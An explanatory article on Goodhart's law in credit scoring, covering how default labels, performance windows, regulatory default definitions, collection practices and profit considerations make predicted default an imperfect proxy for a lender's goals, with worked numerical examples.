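# Goodhart's law in credit scoring: when predicting default stops serving the lender's goals

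## What does a credit-scoring model predict, and what does the lender want from it?

Credit scoring uses statistical models to decide who gets a loan and, often, at what price. The models predict default, which means roughly that a borrower stops paying as agreed, and lenders apply them to credit cards, car loans, mortgages and small personal loans. Lenders want a loan book that earns money, stays lawful and survives a bad year, and they use the predicted chance of default as a measurable proxy for these goals. Goodhart's law bears on credit scoring because lenders rely on this proxy. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control something.

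### From application to decision

Suppose Carla asks a bank for $10,000 to replace her car. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from the Danish lender Nykredit, lists what a borrower provides when applying: income statements, tax information, an overview of assets and debts, a household budget and the purpose of the loan. The bank adds whatever it can get from credit bureaus, which pool repayment histories from many lenders, and its own records if Carla is already a customer.

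A scorecard turns all this into a score, a single number that ranks applicants by risk. The usual method is still logistic regression, which estimates the probability of default p from a weighted sum of the applicant's data:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as income or the number of recent missed payments, and each b is a weight. Lenders usually rescale the result so that a higher score means a lower chance of default. They then set a cut-off and approve applicants who score at or above it. If Carla scores 655 and the cut-off is 640, she gets the loan, while someone with 610 does not. Both belong to the applicant population, which is everyone who applies, including the people the bank turns away.

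A score gives a lender more control over approvals than a yes-or-no prediction does, as Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring practitioner, explains in *Comment*. A model that outputs only "default" or "repay" fixes the share of applications that the lender declines. With a score, the lender can move the cut-off to suit its staff's workload, or to trade profit against volume of business. Brunholm and colleagues note that lenders also use the estimated probability of default to price loans, set money aside for expected losses and work out how much capital regulators require them to hold.

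### What the model learns from past loans

The weights come from old loans. Each loan becomes a training example that pairs what the lender knew on the day of the application with a label, also called the target variable, which records how the loan turned out. The lender sets the label by watching for trouble during a period after the loan starts, called the performance window. *LendNova* (2026), a paper on assessing credit risk with language models, uses data on people who opened a credit card before the end of August 2018. The inputs are a snapshot of each customer just before the application. The label is 1 if, within 18 months, the lender wrote the account off as uncollectible or the customer fell 90 days or more behind on payments, and 0 otherwise.

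Fitting the model means choosing weights that make its predictions agree with the labels. A common measure of disagreement is the log loss, averaged over N loans:

−(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the label of loan i and pᵢ is the predicted probability of default. A loan that defaulted after a prediction of 2% adds about 3.9 to the sum; after a prediction of 20%, it would have added 1.6. The formula contains only y and p, so the interest the loan earned, whether the decision was lawful, and the customer's later business don't affect the weights unless somebody builds them into the label or adds a term. A borrower who never missed a payment and one who fell 80 days behind before catching up are both labeled 0.

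A model can predict its label very accurately and still be the wrong model. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, describe a widely used American healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. Its spending predictions appeared accurate for both Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

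Their paper addresses a subtler version of the problem, in which past decisions have already shaped the recorded outcomes. The ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome Y for people with data X under whatever treatment they received. The decision-maker may need E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention. Lending has a similar problem because, as Gayler points out, default depends partly on what the lender does after granting the loan. If the bank phones a struggling borrower early and agrees to smaller instalments, its records may show a good payer, and the model will rate similar people as safe. The bank has no repayment outcomes for applicants it declined.

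Analysts easily miss this, and so do the language models they increasingly use for this work. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. Without a hint in the prompt, the five newest accounted for the effect of past decisions in 78% of employment responses, but in only 23% of child-welfare and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, success across the models reached 99–100%. None of the three settings was lending, but somebody has to specify the target there too.

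### What the lender wants, and why it settles for default

Most lenders want profit, and most also have other goals that sometimes conflict with it. A new entrant may accept thin margins to gain volume. The board, or the investors who fund the loans, may cap losses whatever the expected return. Banks may also want to reduce the capital they are required to hold. Under regulators' Internal Ratings Based approach, a bank's own estimates of default risk help determine that requirement, and lower estimates generally reduce it. Many lenders hope for repeat customers, who cost little to find. A state development bank or a credit union may have a public mandate, such as lending to small farmers or to people with no borrowing history.

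A lender must also treat applicants lawfully, even when doing so lowers its return. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Upstart, an American consumer lender, agreed in 2020 with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the law firm Relman Colfax to an investigation of racial discrimination in its lending model. The investigators found a legally relevant gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants, then searched for an alternative model with similar performance and a smaller gap. If such a model exists, US law may require a lender to switch to it, even if the current model predicts default accurately.

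No database column records all of this. People in the industry call it "creditworthiness", and Black and colleagues use that word as an example of a broad aim that has to be turned into something recorded, such as the probability of a missed payment. In an exercise they ran with 37 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine-learning course, the finance team defined its task as assessing creditworthiness, which a model can't predict until it is defined in those terms.

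Lenders choose to predict default largely because it is convenient. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they pick targets. They used five criteria: validity (whether the target captures what they are after), simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources a target requires. The sample did not include lenders, but default would do well on such criteria. It is binary, so it suits standard methods, and it can be observed fairly soon. Gayler puts the necessary window at a year or more, whereas the profit on a five-year loan stays uncertain until the loan ends.

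Regulators also ask for this default label. Brunholm and colleagues based theirs on European Banking Authority guidelines, under which being more than 90 days past due is one of several triggers for default, and used a 12-month window to match the capital rules. A bank that must produce the label for its regulator can reuse it for credit scoring at little extra cost.

Default is still a reasonable thing to predict. A lender typically loses money on a defaulted loan, and Brunholm and colleagues cite evidence that better ranking by default risk raises profitability. But default is an informative but incomplete proxy for the lender's goals, and it takes time to observe. Gayler estimates that the oldest data are commonly three years old when a scorecard goes live, because the lender has to wait for outcomes and then build the model. The lender may then use the scorecard for another three years,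 sometimes more than five.

### How lenders grade a ranking

Lenders judge a scorecard mainly by how well it ranks good payers above bad ones. Suppose the bank had ignored its cut-off as a test and lent to Carla and four other applicants.

| Applicant | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 720 | repaid |
| Ben | 690 | repaid |
| Carla | 655 | defaulted |
| Dev | 610 | repaid |
| Eve | 560 | defaulted |

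The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the share of pairs of one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted that the score puts in the right order, with a tie counting as half. If Ana, Ben and Dev repaid and Carla and Eve defaulted, there are six such pairs. The score correctly ranks Ana and Ben above both defaulters and Dev above Eve, but it wrongly ranks Dev below Carla. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than ranking the applicants at random. The curve plots the share of defaulters a lender would turn away against the share of good payers it would lose, as the cut-off moves.

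The Gini coefficient is the same information on another scale:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

For the five applicants it comes to 0.67, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Zero now means no ranking power and 1 means a perfect ranking. Both figures depend only on how the applicants are ordered, so they would be the same if Eve had scored 300 or Carla had borrowed five times as much.

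*Credit Scores* (2024) puts the Gini of a conventional American credit score at roughly 0.7 on data from the bureau Experian, and that of a machine-learning model at 0.8 to 0.84. Brunholm and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.90 (a Gini of 0.80) on people who had already held a loan for at least a year. A bank knows things about these borrowers that it cannot know about a new applicant. Such figures are hard to compare across lenders because, according to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), the Gini a model can reach depends strongly on how separable the good and bad payers in the data are.

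### Goodhart's law

The law comes from monetary policy. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank of England asked him around 1970 to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable. He and his colleagues estimated an equation linking that demand to incomes and interest rates, and the relationship looked quite stable. At the time, the Bank restrained lending through direct controls on the main banks. The equation became one argument for lifting those controls, because if higher interest rates reliably reduced the demand for money, the Bank could rely on interest rates alone.

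The new regime began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of it to the change of regime itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much better rates. He also noticed that such equations were performing poorly in most developed countries, which is hard to blame on British policy, and that the worst failure almost always involved whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

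Goodhart stated his law in what he calls a jocular footnote, in a paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists that paper as the first reference to the law. He wrote that a regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by somebody who wants to use it for control. In *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) named consumer credit scoring among the practices in direct tension with the law.

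The footnote did not specify a mechanism, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. In its basic set-up, a decision-maker has a goal G, can see only a proxy M, and accepts every case in which M is at least some threshold c. The decision-maker could be a lender, with M as the credit score and c as the cut-off.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy M equals the goal G plus noise, so selecting for high M also selects for positive noise. A lender that approves the highest scores will approve some applicants whose scores are too high because their latest missed payment has not yet reached the credit bureau. If true quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and have the same variance, and the noise averages zero, then applicants who score 40 points above the average are, on average, only 20 points above it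 in true quality. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

The extremal variant arises when selection reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds. A lender that keeps raising its cut-off may end up with people who have barely borrowed, and whose spotless records are a poor guide to how they would handle a large loan. In the causal variant, the decision-maker's own intervention breaks the relationship. A bank might notice that customers who use a small share of their credit limit rarely default, and raise everyone's limit, which lowers that share without making anyone better able to pay. The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims, such as an applicant who pays to be added to a stranger's old, well-managed card account.

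*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant does not feel like something the original law was about, and that a definition wide enough to include it is very wide. The objection has some force, because nobody in the regressional case changes their behaviour and ordinary statistics can correct for much of it. But the lender still selects applicants by score, and among those who clear the cut-off, score and true quality are generally less closely correlated than among all applicants.

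### A wrong target, or a target gone wrong

A misspecified target differs from the lender's goal before anyone reacts to it. In a Goodhart effect, the link between a measure and a goal weakens because people base decisions on the measure. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the problem would exist if no lender used the scorecard. If the label counts a customer who repays in full after a month, leaving almost no interest, as a complete success, the flaw would still exist, so the target is misspecified. But applicants pay for a place on a stranger's card account only because lenders use the scorecard, so the distortion this causes is a Goodhart effect.

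These problems need separate remedies, because fixing one does not fix the other. A lender can correct a misspecified target, such as one that leaves out profit, by choosing a better label. It can address applicants' manipulation of their records by guarding the model's inputs.

In practice, misspecified targets and Goodhart effects often occur together. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of decision-making agents, treats Goodhart's law as what amplifies misspecification. Borrowers who repay early do little harm while loan officers choose borrowers on other grounds, but they matter more once a strict cut-off fills the loan book with them. The two problems also become harder to tell apart over time, because a lender's second scorecard is trained on loans that its first one approved. By then, a distortion that began as a Goodhart effect is part of the training data, and it will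 look like a target that was wrong from the start to whoever builds the new model.

A scorecard can also deteriorate without either problem. Gayler considers population drift, a change over time in who applies and how they behave, a particular concern in credit scoring because the data are so old. *Credit Scores* reports that the Gini of the conventional score fell from above 0.7 to about 0.69 in 2011, after the Great Recession. The drop alone doesn't show whether it came from borrowers who had learned to game the score or from borrowers who had lost their jobs.

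## Who decides what counts as a default, and how does the choice change the model?

A score's Gini can also fall because the lender has changed what it records as a default. The lender chooses how late a payment has to be, how long to observe each loan, and how to treat borrowers who are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Regulators set part of this definition for banks. Collections staff also influence which loans are labeled as defaults, usually without thinking about the models that will be trained on those labels. Some companies end up predicting whatever outcome they already have data on.

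### From a payment record to a label

Finlay's *Using Genetic Algorithms to Develop Scoring Models For Alternative Measures of Performance* used a fairly typical label. The credit bureau Experian UK supplied applications from April to June 2002 and each account's performance 12 months after application. An account was good if it was no more than one month in arrears and bad if it was three months or more in arrears. Removing outliers and the accounts in between left 88,792 accounts, of which 75,528 were good and 13,264 (14.9%) were bad.

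To see how much depends on such rules, suppose the bank grants Carla her car loan on 1 January, with an instalment due on the first of each month from February. She pays on time through April, but then her employer cuts her hours and she misses the May, June, July and August instalments. On 20 August, 111 days after the first missed instalment, she borrows from her sister and pays everything overdue. She pays on time for the rest of the year, but the following February she loses her job and never pays again.

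| Rule | Carla's position | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Bad if 30 or more days late at any time in the first 6 months | 60 days late on 30 June | bad |
| Finlay's thresholds, applied to her position at the end of month 6 | two months behind | removed |
| Bad if more than 90 days late at any time in the first 12 months | 111 days late on 20 August | bad |
| Bad if more than 180 days late at any time in the first 12 months | never more than 111 days late | good |
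| Finlay's thresholds, applied to her position at the end of month 12 | up to date | good |

Carla's application is the same in every row, so the model would learn different things from the same facts depending on which row's label it was trained on. With a snapshot at the end of December, she counts as a good payer, although she stops paying altogether only weeks later.

Such changes can alter who a model selects, as well as how individual cases look in the data. Black and colleagues describe two models for choosing taxpayers to audit. One predicted the amount of misreported tax, and the other predicted whether that amount exceeded a threshold. Both targets measured the same offence, but the models selected substantially different groups of people.

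A short performance window favours borrowers whose trouble comes late. Suppose there are two groups of 100 borrowers. In the first group, six default in the first year and two afterwards, while in the second, three default in the first year and nine afterwards. A 12-month label makes the second group look half as risky as the first, although it has 12 defaults over the life of the loans and the first has eight. On a five-year loan, a 12-month window leaves out four years of payments. A longer window would capture more of them but make the training data even older.

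Lenders that need labels quickly can count early arrears instead, such as being 30 days late within six months. This gives them more bad cases, and sooner, which is useful for a new product with little history. But some people who are 30 days late have only changed banks or forgotten a payment, and later repay in full, perhaps with a late fee. The label doesn't record how the arrears ended, so the model learns to identify disorganised borrowers as well as insolvent ones.

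Removing the in-between accounts is reasonable because the lender may not know whether it would want those customers again, and calling them good or bad would add noise. But the lender can't remove such customers from its new applicants, because nobody knows yet who they will be. Consider 1,000 seasonal workers, of whom 700 turn out good, 50 bad and 250 in between, and 1,000 office workers, of whom 900 turn out good, 70 bad and 30 in between. Without the in-between accounts, the bad rate is 6.7% for the seasonal workers (50 of 750) and 7.2% for the office workers (70 of 970). The model would rate the seasonal workers as slightly safer, although 30% of them fell clearly behind, compared with 10% of the office workers.

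Removing intermediate accounts also tends to make good and bad payers easier to separate, which inflates the Gini coefficient. An alternative is to keep these accounts as a middle category. Finlay cites a 1997 study by Desai and colleagues that sorted accounts into good, poor and bad payers.

### What regulators count as a default

Banks that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements have less freedom to define default. The Basel Committee (2022), which writes international standards for bank supervision, requires them to record a default when a borrower is more than 90 days late on any material debt to the banking group. National supervisors may extend this limit to as many as 180 days for retail loans. Banks must also record a default, even before the limit is reached, if they consider the borrower unlikely to pay in full without steps such as seizing collateral. Signs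 of this include bankruptcy, the sale of the debt at a material loss, and a "distressed restructuring", in which the bank forgives or postpones a material part of the debt.

In retail lending, a bank may apply the definition to each loan separately. A customer who stops paying a credit card but keeps up with a mortgage then has one loan labeled bad and one labeled good. If the bank applies the definition to the customer as a whole, both loans are labeled bad. Once no trigger applies, the bank treats the loan as performing again, and any later trigger counts as a second default. Under the 90-day rule, Carla would therefore default twice on one loan, first in the summer and again the following spring.

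The Basel Committee also says that a bank's estimated probability of default for retail loans should reflect the average one-year default rate, and that the data must cover at least five years, with a mix of good and bad ones. The applications in Finlay's study all came from a single quarter, which is adequate for comparing statistical methods but far too little for setting capital.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) amended its guidelines on the definition of default in 2026, and the amendments took effect on 19 October. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes official translation of amended guidelines on application of definition* (2026), the changes are narrow. They align the guidelines with the latest EU capital rules and clarify when debts count as past due in non-recourse factoring, where a firm sells its unpaid invoices to a financier who bears the risk of non-payment.

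The EBA kept its 1% threshold for restructured debt. If a bank eases the terms for a borrower in difficulty, and this lowers the present value of the debt by more than 1%, the bank records a default. Suppose it lets Carla postpone all her remaining payments and charges no interest for the delay. At an annual rate of 9%, a postponement of m months lowers the value of the debt by this share:

1 − 1.09^(−m/12)

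The present value falls by about 0.7% for the one-month holiday, which passes the test, and 2.1% for the three-month holiday, which counts as a default. If the bank charges full interest for the three months, the present value doesn't fall at all, so the longer holiday passes too, even though Carla ends up paying more. The bank might still have to record a default on other grounds, but the result of the 1% test alone depends on how the bank prices the delay, and hardly at all on how much trouble Carla is in.

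In a follow-up review, the EBA found strong implementation of its default guidelines across all the jurisdictions it examined. That helps supervisors compare banks' figures. But a bank can apply the definition perfectly and still have a poor target for approving loans, since a customer who repays everything with interest, but 91 days late, counts as a default.

### How the lender's own conduct changes the label

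A lender may phone a borrower who falls behind, agree to smaller instalments, grant a payment holiday or replace the loan with a new one. Any of these can keep the loan from ever being recorded as a default.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, compared AI and human callers collecting late payments from consumer borrowers. Using a randomized experiment and a regression discontinuity (a comparison of cases just either side of a threshold), they found that AI callers were substantially less effective. Switching from AI to human callers six days into the delinquency closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers first called by AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

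Zhou and Wang (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Debt Collection*, found that AI did better than human collection officers at a different task, planning the calls. In their randomized field experiment in the Netherlands, the algorithm's decisions produced higher repayment rates with fewer calls. This is compatible with the result of the other experiment, in which AI made the calls. In both, repayment depended on how the collector worked as well as on who had borrowed. A 1% difference in one late payment is small, though, and because it measures money repaid, a lender can't use it to estimate how many loans would have crossed the 90-day line under a different collection policy.

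Collection practices distort a scorecard when they differ between groups of borrowers. Suppose a lender's most experienced team handles all loans above $20,000, and 100 of every 1,000 borrowers fall 60 days behind on large and small loans alike. If the experienced team prevents 60 of those 100 from defaulting and the ordinary team prevents 40, the recorded default rates will be 4% for large loans and 6% for small ones. A model trained on these records will rate large loans as safer, even after the lender moves the experienced team to other work. The Basel Committee partly recognises this problem. It requires banks to account for changes in lending and recovery practice when they estimate risk, and notes that a bank's skill in collecting debts strongly affects how much it recovers.

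Payment holidays cause a similar distortion, particularly if the lender grants them only to customers who ask. If two borrowers lose the same kind of job, one may phone the bank and get three months' grace and a good label, while the other is too embarrassed to phone and gets a bad label. The model then partly learns to predict which kinds of people ask for help.

Refinancing can hide arrears more thoroughly. Suppose Carla is 80 days late and owes $9,000, and the bank gives her a new loan of $9,500 with smaller instalments, which pays off the old loan and its arrears. The database shows the old loan as repaid in full, and the new one starts at zero days late with a fresh performance window. If she stops paying in month 13 of the new loan, a 12-month label counts both loans as good. An analyst who links the two loans can see a single debt that Carla stopped paying, but only if the database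 records why each loan closed.

Lenders can get much the same result without writing a new loan by resetting the count of late days on the old one, which the industry calls re-ageing. The Basel Committee allows this but requires a documented policy on who may approve it, how old and how late an account must be to qualify, and how often the bank may do it. The bank must also reassess whether the borrower can pay. If it still treats the account much like others that have passed the cut-off, it must record a default regardless of the reset count.

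Whether such a label is misspecified or has suffered a Goodhart effect depends on why the bank acted. A bank that reschedules loans because its customers recover better that way would do so even if nobody counted defaults, so its label is misspecified: it records hardship poorly, but not because anyone was trying to change the count. If a branch manager reschedules loans on day 85 because head office ranks branches by how many loans reach day 90, the label has suffered a Goodhart effect. The loan records may look identical in both cases, although a cluster of reschedulings just before day 90 would be suspicious.

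### A target that changed to fit the data

In lending and related businesses, a model's target can move far from its original purpose before anyone has trained a working model. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes one such case involving CarCorp, a pseudonym for the car-finance subsidiary of a large American e-commerce and media company. One of the two researchers worked at the parent company as a data scientist for six months in 2017, conducting more than 50 interviews and taking over 400 pages of field notes.

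CarCorp collected details of people who wanted to finance a car but had low credit scores, between 300 and 600, or limited credit histories, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. It didn't lend money itself. Each lead contained a name, an address, and mortgage and employment details. The project manager wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

At first, nobody could say what lead quality meant. Some staff thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead was one that brought the dealer business, and narrowed this to whether the person could get finance. Each dealer had its own approval process, so the target became approval by a particular dealer, and the task became matching people with the dealers most likely to finance them.

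That would have been a sensible target, but CarCorp lacked the data for it. It processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it which ones they approved, and the rest had little reason to. The data scientists advised the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

They turned to credit scores, which strongly influenced dealers' decisions. US law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, and people had no reason to give it to a company that made no lending decisions. CarCorp had a score range for about 10% of its leads, either reported by the person or bought from a third party. Adding these ranges had improved its predictions of who could get finance. The business team hoped that machine learning could predict the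 ranges for the other 90%, which its own analysts had found hard to do with traditional statistics.

Even the 10% were awkward to use, because suppliers divided scores into different ranges. One might use 476–525 and 526–575, while another used 451–500 and 501–550. The business analysts suggested reducing all the ranges to two classes, below 500 and above it, because according to market research and industry lore, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. This resolved most of the overlaps, but not the range 476–525, which included people on both sides of 500. Many leads fell into that range, and they were the borderline cases CarCorp most needed to get right.

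On those leads, the models did at best slightly better than a coin flip. The team tried adding free IRS data on incomes and housing in each ZIP code, but the models didn't improve. It considered buying data from Experian, but the data scientist couldn't tell whether the data would help without buying it first, and the team decided against it. Two months later the company halted the project.

The data scientist blamed the data, while a business analyst thought the problem was that nearly all the leads had poor credit. He thought a model could probably tell a score of 750 from one of 450, but CarCorp needed to separate different kinds of low score, and people have low scores for many reasons that lead forms don't record. His explanation is plausible, but it only covers why the team couldn't predict a score of 500. It remained unknown whether the team could have predicted approval by a particular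 dealer, which was much closer to what CarCorp wanted.

Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. The credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for the person's ability to get finance, which stood in for the quality of the lead. Each substitution was reasonable, but the errors accumulate. If each measure equals a multiple of the one before it plus independent noise, the correlations multiply along the chain. With a correlation of 0.8 at each of the three steps, the credit score's correlation with lead quality would be only 0.8³, or about 0.51. A model's imperfect prediction of the score would correlate even less with lead quality. The 0.8 is illustrative, since CarCorp couldn't measure most of these links.

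The two formulations would also have treated people differently. Under the matching version, CarCorp could still have sent someone with a score of 480 to a dealer who had financed similar customers. Under the two-class version, it might never have sent that person to any dealer. But matching would also have reproduced any prejudice in dealers' past decisions, whereas a score threshold might have led dealers to consider people they usually ignored, so Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer. They report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice.

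The problem at CarCorp was purely a misspecified target, because the project stopped before any dealer or borrower could react to it. This is a single case, and a seller of leads has different interests from a lender, although Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company. The data scientists Guerdan interviewed also named predictability and the resources a target requires among their criteria, and these two changed the target most at CarCorp.

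### Bank accounts in place of loans

Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, went further and used a label that involves no loans. It records whether a person has an account at a formal financial institution. Their data came from household surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda between 2016 and 2018, of whom 14% had an account. They wanted to find out whether a credit-scoring model would give some groups less explainable decisions than others.

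They defend the choice on three grounds. First, they argue that having a bank account captures the initial decision lenders in the region have to make, which is whom to consider at all among people without credit records. Second, as far as they know, no public African dataset on defaults records gender, education, country and rural or urban residence as well as these surveys do. Third, their method needs only groups to compare and a yes-or-no label, which can stand for anything.

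Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gaps they found can't be assumed to carry over to default, because account ownership and default may relate differently to education or residence. Account ownership also depends on where banks open branches and what documents they require, while lenders observe default only among people they have already approved. A rural respondent may lack an account because the nearest branch is too far away, which doesn't affect whether that person would repay. The researchers therefore describe their work as an audit of who gets considered for credit, not of how borrowers repay. They had planned a check on real loan outcomes from the microloan platform Kiva but dropped it for lack of time.

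High accuracy doesn't solve any of these problems. Their model reached an AUC of 0.869 when predicting account ownership, against 0.776 for the same kind of model predicting whether Taiwanese credit-card holders would default the following month. The datasets differ too much for a strict comparison, but someone who looked only at the AUC would prefer the account-ownership model, which was trained without any loan data.

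Their results also cast doubt on the argument that the method works whatever the label means. The model adds a machine-learning correction to a logistic regression, and they measure how much of each prediction comes from the logistic part, which is easier to explain to an applicant. In Taiwan, 69.5% of the people with the most explainable predictions defaulted, which is convenient for a lender that may have to give reasons for a refusal. In East Africa, 53.8% of the people with the most explainable predictions had a bank account, against 14% overall. Kanziga and colleagues treat this as the same pattern in both places, although they acknowledge that their measure depends on which outcome is coded as 1. But the pattern would help explain refusals in Taiwan and not in East Africa, where the most explainable predictions were for the people a lender would be most likely to accept.

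## When is a loan with a low risk of default a bad loan for the lender?

Even a careful definition of default covers only whether a borrower stopped paying, not how much the lender made or lost. Two borrowers who are equally likely to repay may pay very different amounts of interest. Finlay (2010) argues in *Credit scoring for profitability objectives* that sorting customers into good and bad payers misspecifies what commercial lenders want, which is better described by amounts of money such as bad debt, revenue and profit.

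### The break-even risk

Let p be the chance of default, R the revenue from a borrower who repays, and L the lender's loss if the borrower defaults. The expected profit on the loan is

(1 − p)R − pL

The loan breaks even when (1 − p)R = pL. Adding pR to both sides gives R = p(R + L), so the break-even risk is

p* = R / (R + L)

A loan with a default risk below p* makes money on average. Suppose two people apply for loans, and the lender would lose $6,000 on each loan that defaulted.

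| | Borrower A | Borrower B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default (p) | 2% | 6% |
| Revenue if repaid (R) | $150 | $900 |
| Loss on default (L) | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Expected profit | $147 − $120 = $27 | $846 − $360 = $486 |
| Break-even risk | 2.4% | 13% |

A lender that declines everyone with a risk above 5% accepts A and rejects B, although B's loan is worth 18 times as much. Small changes can also make A's loan unprofitable. If processing the application costs $40, the lender loses $13 on average. If A's true risk is 3% instead of 2%, the lender loses $34.50 on average even before that cost, whereas B's loan would still earn $417 at a risk of 7%. The 6% must be B's risk at the price B will actually pay, because a higher price can itself cause defaults.

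*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses a simpler version, in which the bank earns the interest if the borrower repays and loses the whole loan otherwise. If z is the interest as a share of the loan, the bank breaks even when the risk of default is z/(1 + z), which is 9.1% when z is 10% and 20% when z is 25%. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the loan, but a loan ten times as large on the same terms has ten times the expected gain or loss, with the same default label.

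### Late defaults and recoveries

A single figure for L hides the date on which the borrower stops paying. Consider a $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% interest a month, with instalments of about $332. Before funding costs and any recovery, the lender's result depends on how many instalments it receives:

| Instalments paid | Total received | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $1,993 | −$8,007 |
| 24 | $7,971 | −$2,029 |
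| 31 | $10,296 | +$296 |
| 36 | $11,957 | +$1,957 |

The first three borrowers all default. With a 12-month performance window, only the first counts as bad, even though the lender lost $2,029 on the second. If the label covered the whole loan, all three would count as bad, even though the third paid back more than the lender had advanced.

The lender may also recover something after a default, by repossessing a car or pursuing the debt. *Forecasting Probability of Default for Consumer Loan Management with Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) includes this as a recovery rate, the share of the amount owed that the lender still collects. Suppose a lender advances $10,000 and is due $11,500 in return. If it recovers nothing after a default, it breaks even at a 13% risk of default. If it recovers 40% of the $11,500, its loss falls to $5,400 and it breaks even at a 21.7% risk. The lender could then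 accept a riskier borrower who offers good collateral.

Recoveries matter much less on credit cards, which usually have no collateral. In *Credit Card Banking*, Drechsler, Jung and colleagues (2025) found that large American banks wrote off about 5% of card balances a year and recovered only about a tenth of that.

### Good payers who repay early

A loan repaid early still counts as a non-default, but a borrower who repays the $10,000 after one month pays only $100 in interest instead of $1,957. For this reason, *Modelling Prepayment and Default under Changing Credit Market Conditions* (2025) treats early repayment and default as the two main risks to a consumer loan's net present value, which is today's value of its future payments minus the amount lent. *Optimizing profit scoring in P2P lending using prepayment and IRR* classifies loans repaid early separately from both defaults and loans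 that run to term.

How bad early repayment looks depends on the measure of return. Wang and Ni (2020), in *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending via Integrating Credit Scoring*, measure the annualised return as

(total paid / amount lent)^(1/years)

They give the example of a $6,000 loan at 14.99% over 36 months. The borrower repays it after 16 months, having paid $7,003 in all, for a return of 1.12, or 12% a year. They put the return at 1.13 if the loan had run to term, but that figure includes interest on the full $6,000 for three years. With equal monthly instalments, the debt shrinks over time, so the borrower would pay about $7,487 in total, for a return of only 1.08. By this measure, early repayment raises the lender's return even though the lender collects about $480 less interest. The lender gains if it can quickly lend the money again at a similar rate,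 but loses if it has to spend heavily to find another borrower.

### Card users who never pay interest

With a credit card, the lender doesn't know how much it will earn when it approves the application, because the customer decides how much to borrow. The industry calls customers who pay in full every month transactors, and those who carry debt from month to month revolvers. *Using a Transactor/Revolver Scorecard to Make Credit and Pricing Decisions* (So, Thomas and Seow, 2017) points out that transactors are all good payers, but the lender profits from them only through charges to merchants. Revolvers default more often but bring in most of the profit, through interest.

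Adams, Bord and Katcher (2022), in *Credit Card Profitability*, measured interest and profits on accounts at 13 large American banks from 2014 to 2019. Accounts that had carried debt in every one of the previous 12 months made up 20% of the total and paid 72% of all interest, about $60 a month each. Transactors made up 21% of accounts and paid 0.7% of the interest. Lending produced about 80% of card profits, and late fees and similar charges produced about 16%. The payment service ran at a slight loss because rewards and other costs exceeded the fees it earned.

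People with high credit scores are much less likely to carry a card balance from month to month. Orrick's *Trends and Takeaways from the 2025 Credit CARD Act Report* (2026) puts the share who do at 20% among "superprime" cardholders, who have the highest scores, and at 72–88% in the prime and lower tiers. A card lender that raises its cut-off therefore tends to select people who pay no interest.

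Drechsler and colleagues followed accounts opened between 2015 and 2017 until the end of 2023 and calculated returns after losses and operating costs. Banks earned 6.8% a year on the balances of borrowers and 2.57% on those of transactors. Among borrowers, the return rose from 5% for the highest credit scores to nearly 11% for the lowest, even though annual losses rose from 1.3% to 9.3% of balances.

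Card lenders should not necessarily seek out borrowers with the lowest scores, because card defaults rise together in recessions and a lender can't remove that risk by lending to more people. Drechsler and colleagues find that compensation for this shared risk can fully explain why returns are higher at lower scores. A bank that has to survive a bad year may reasonably prefer the 5%.

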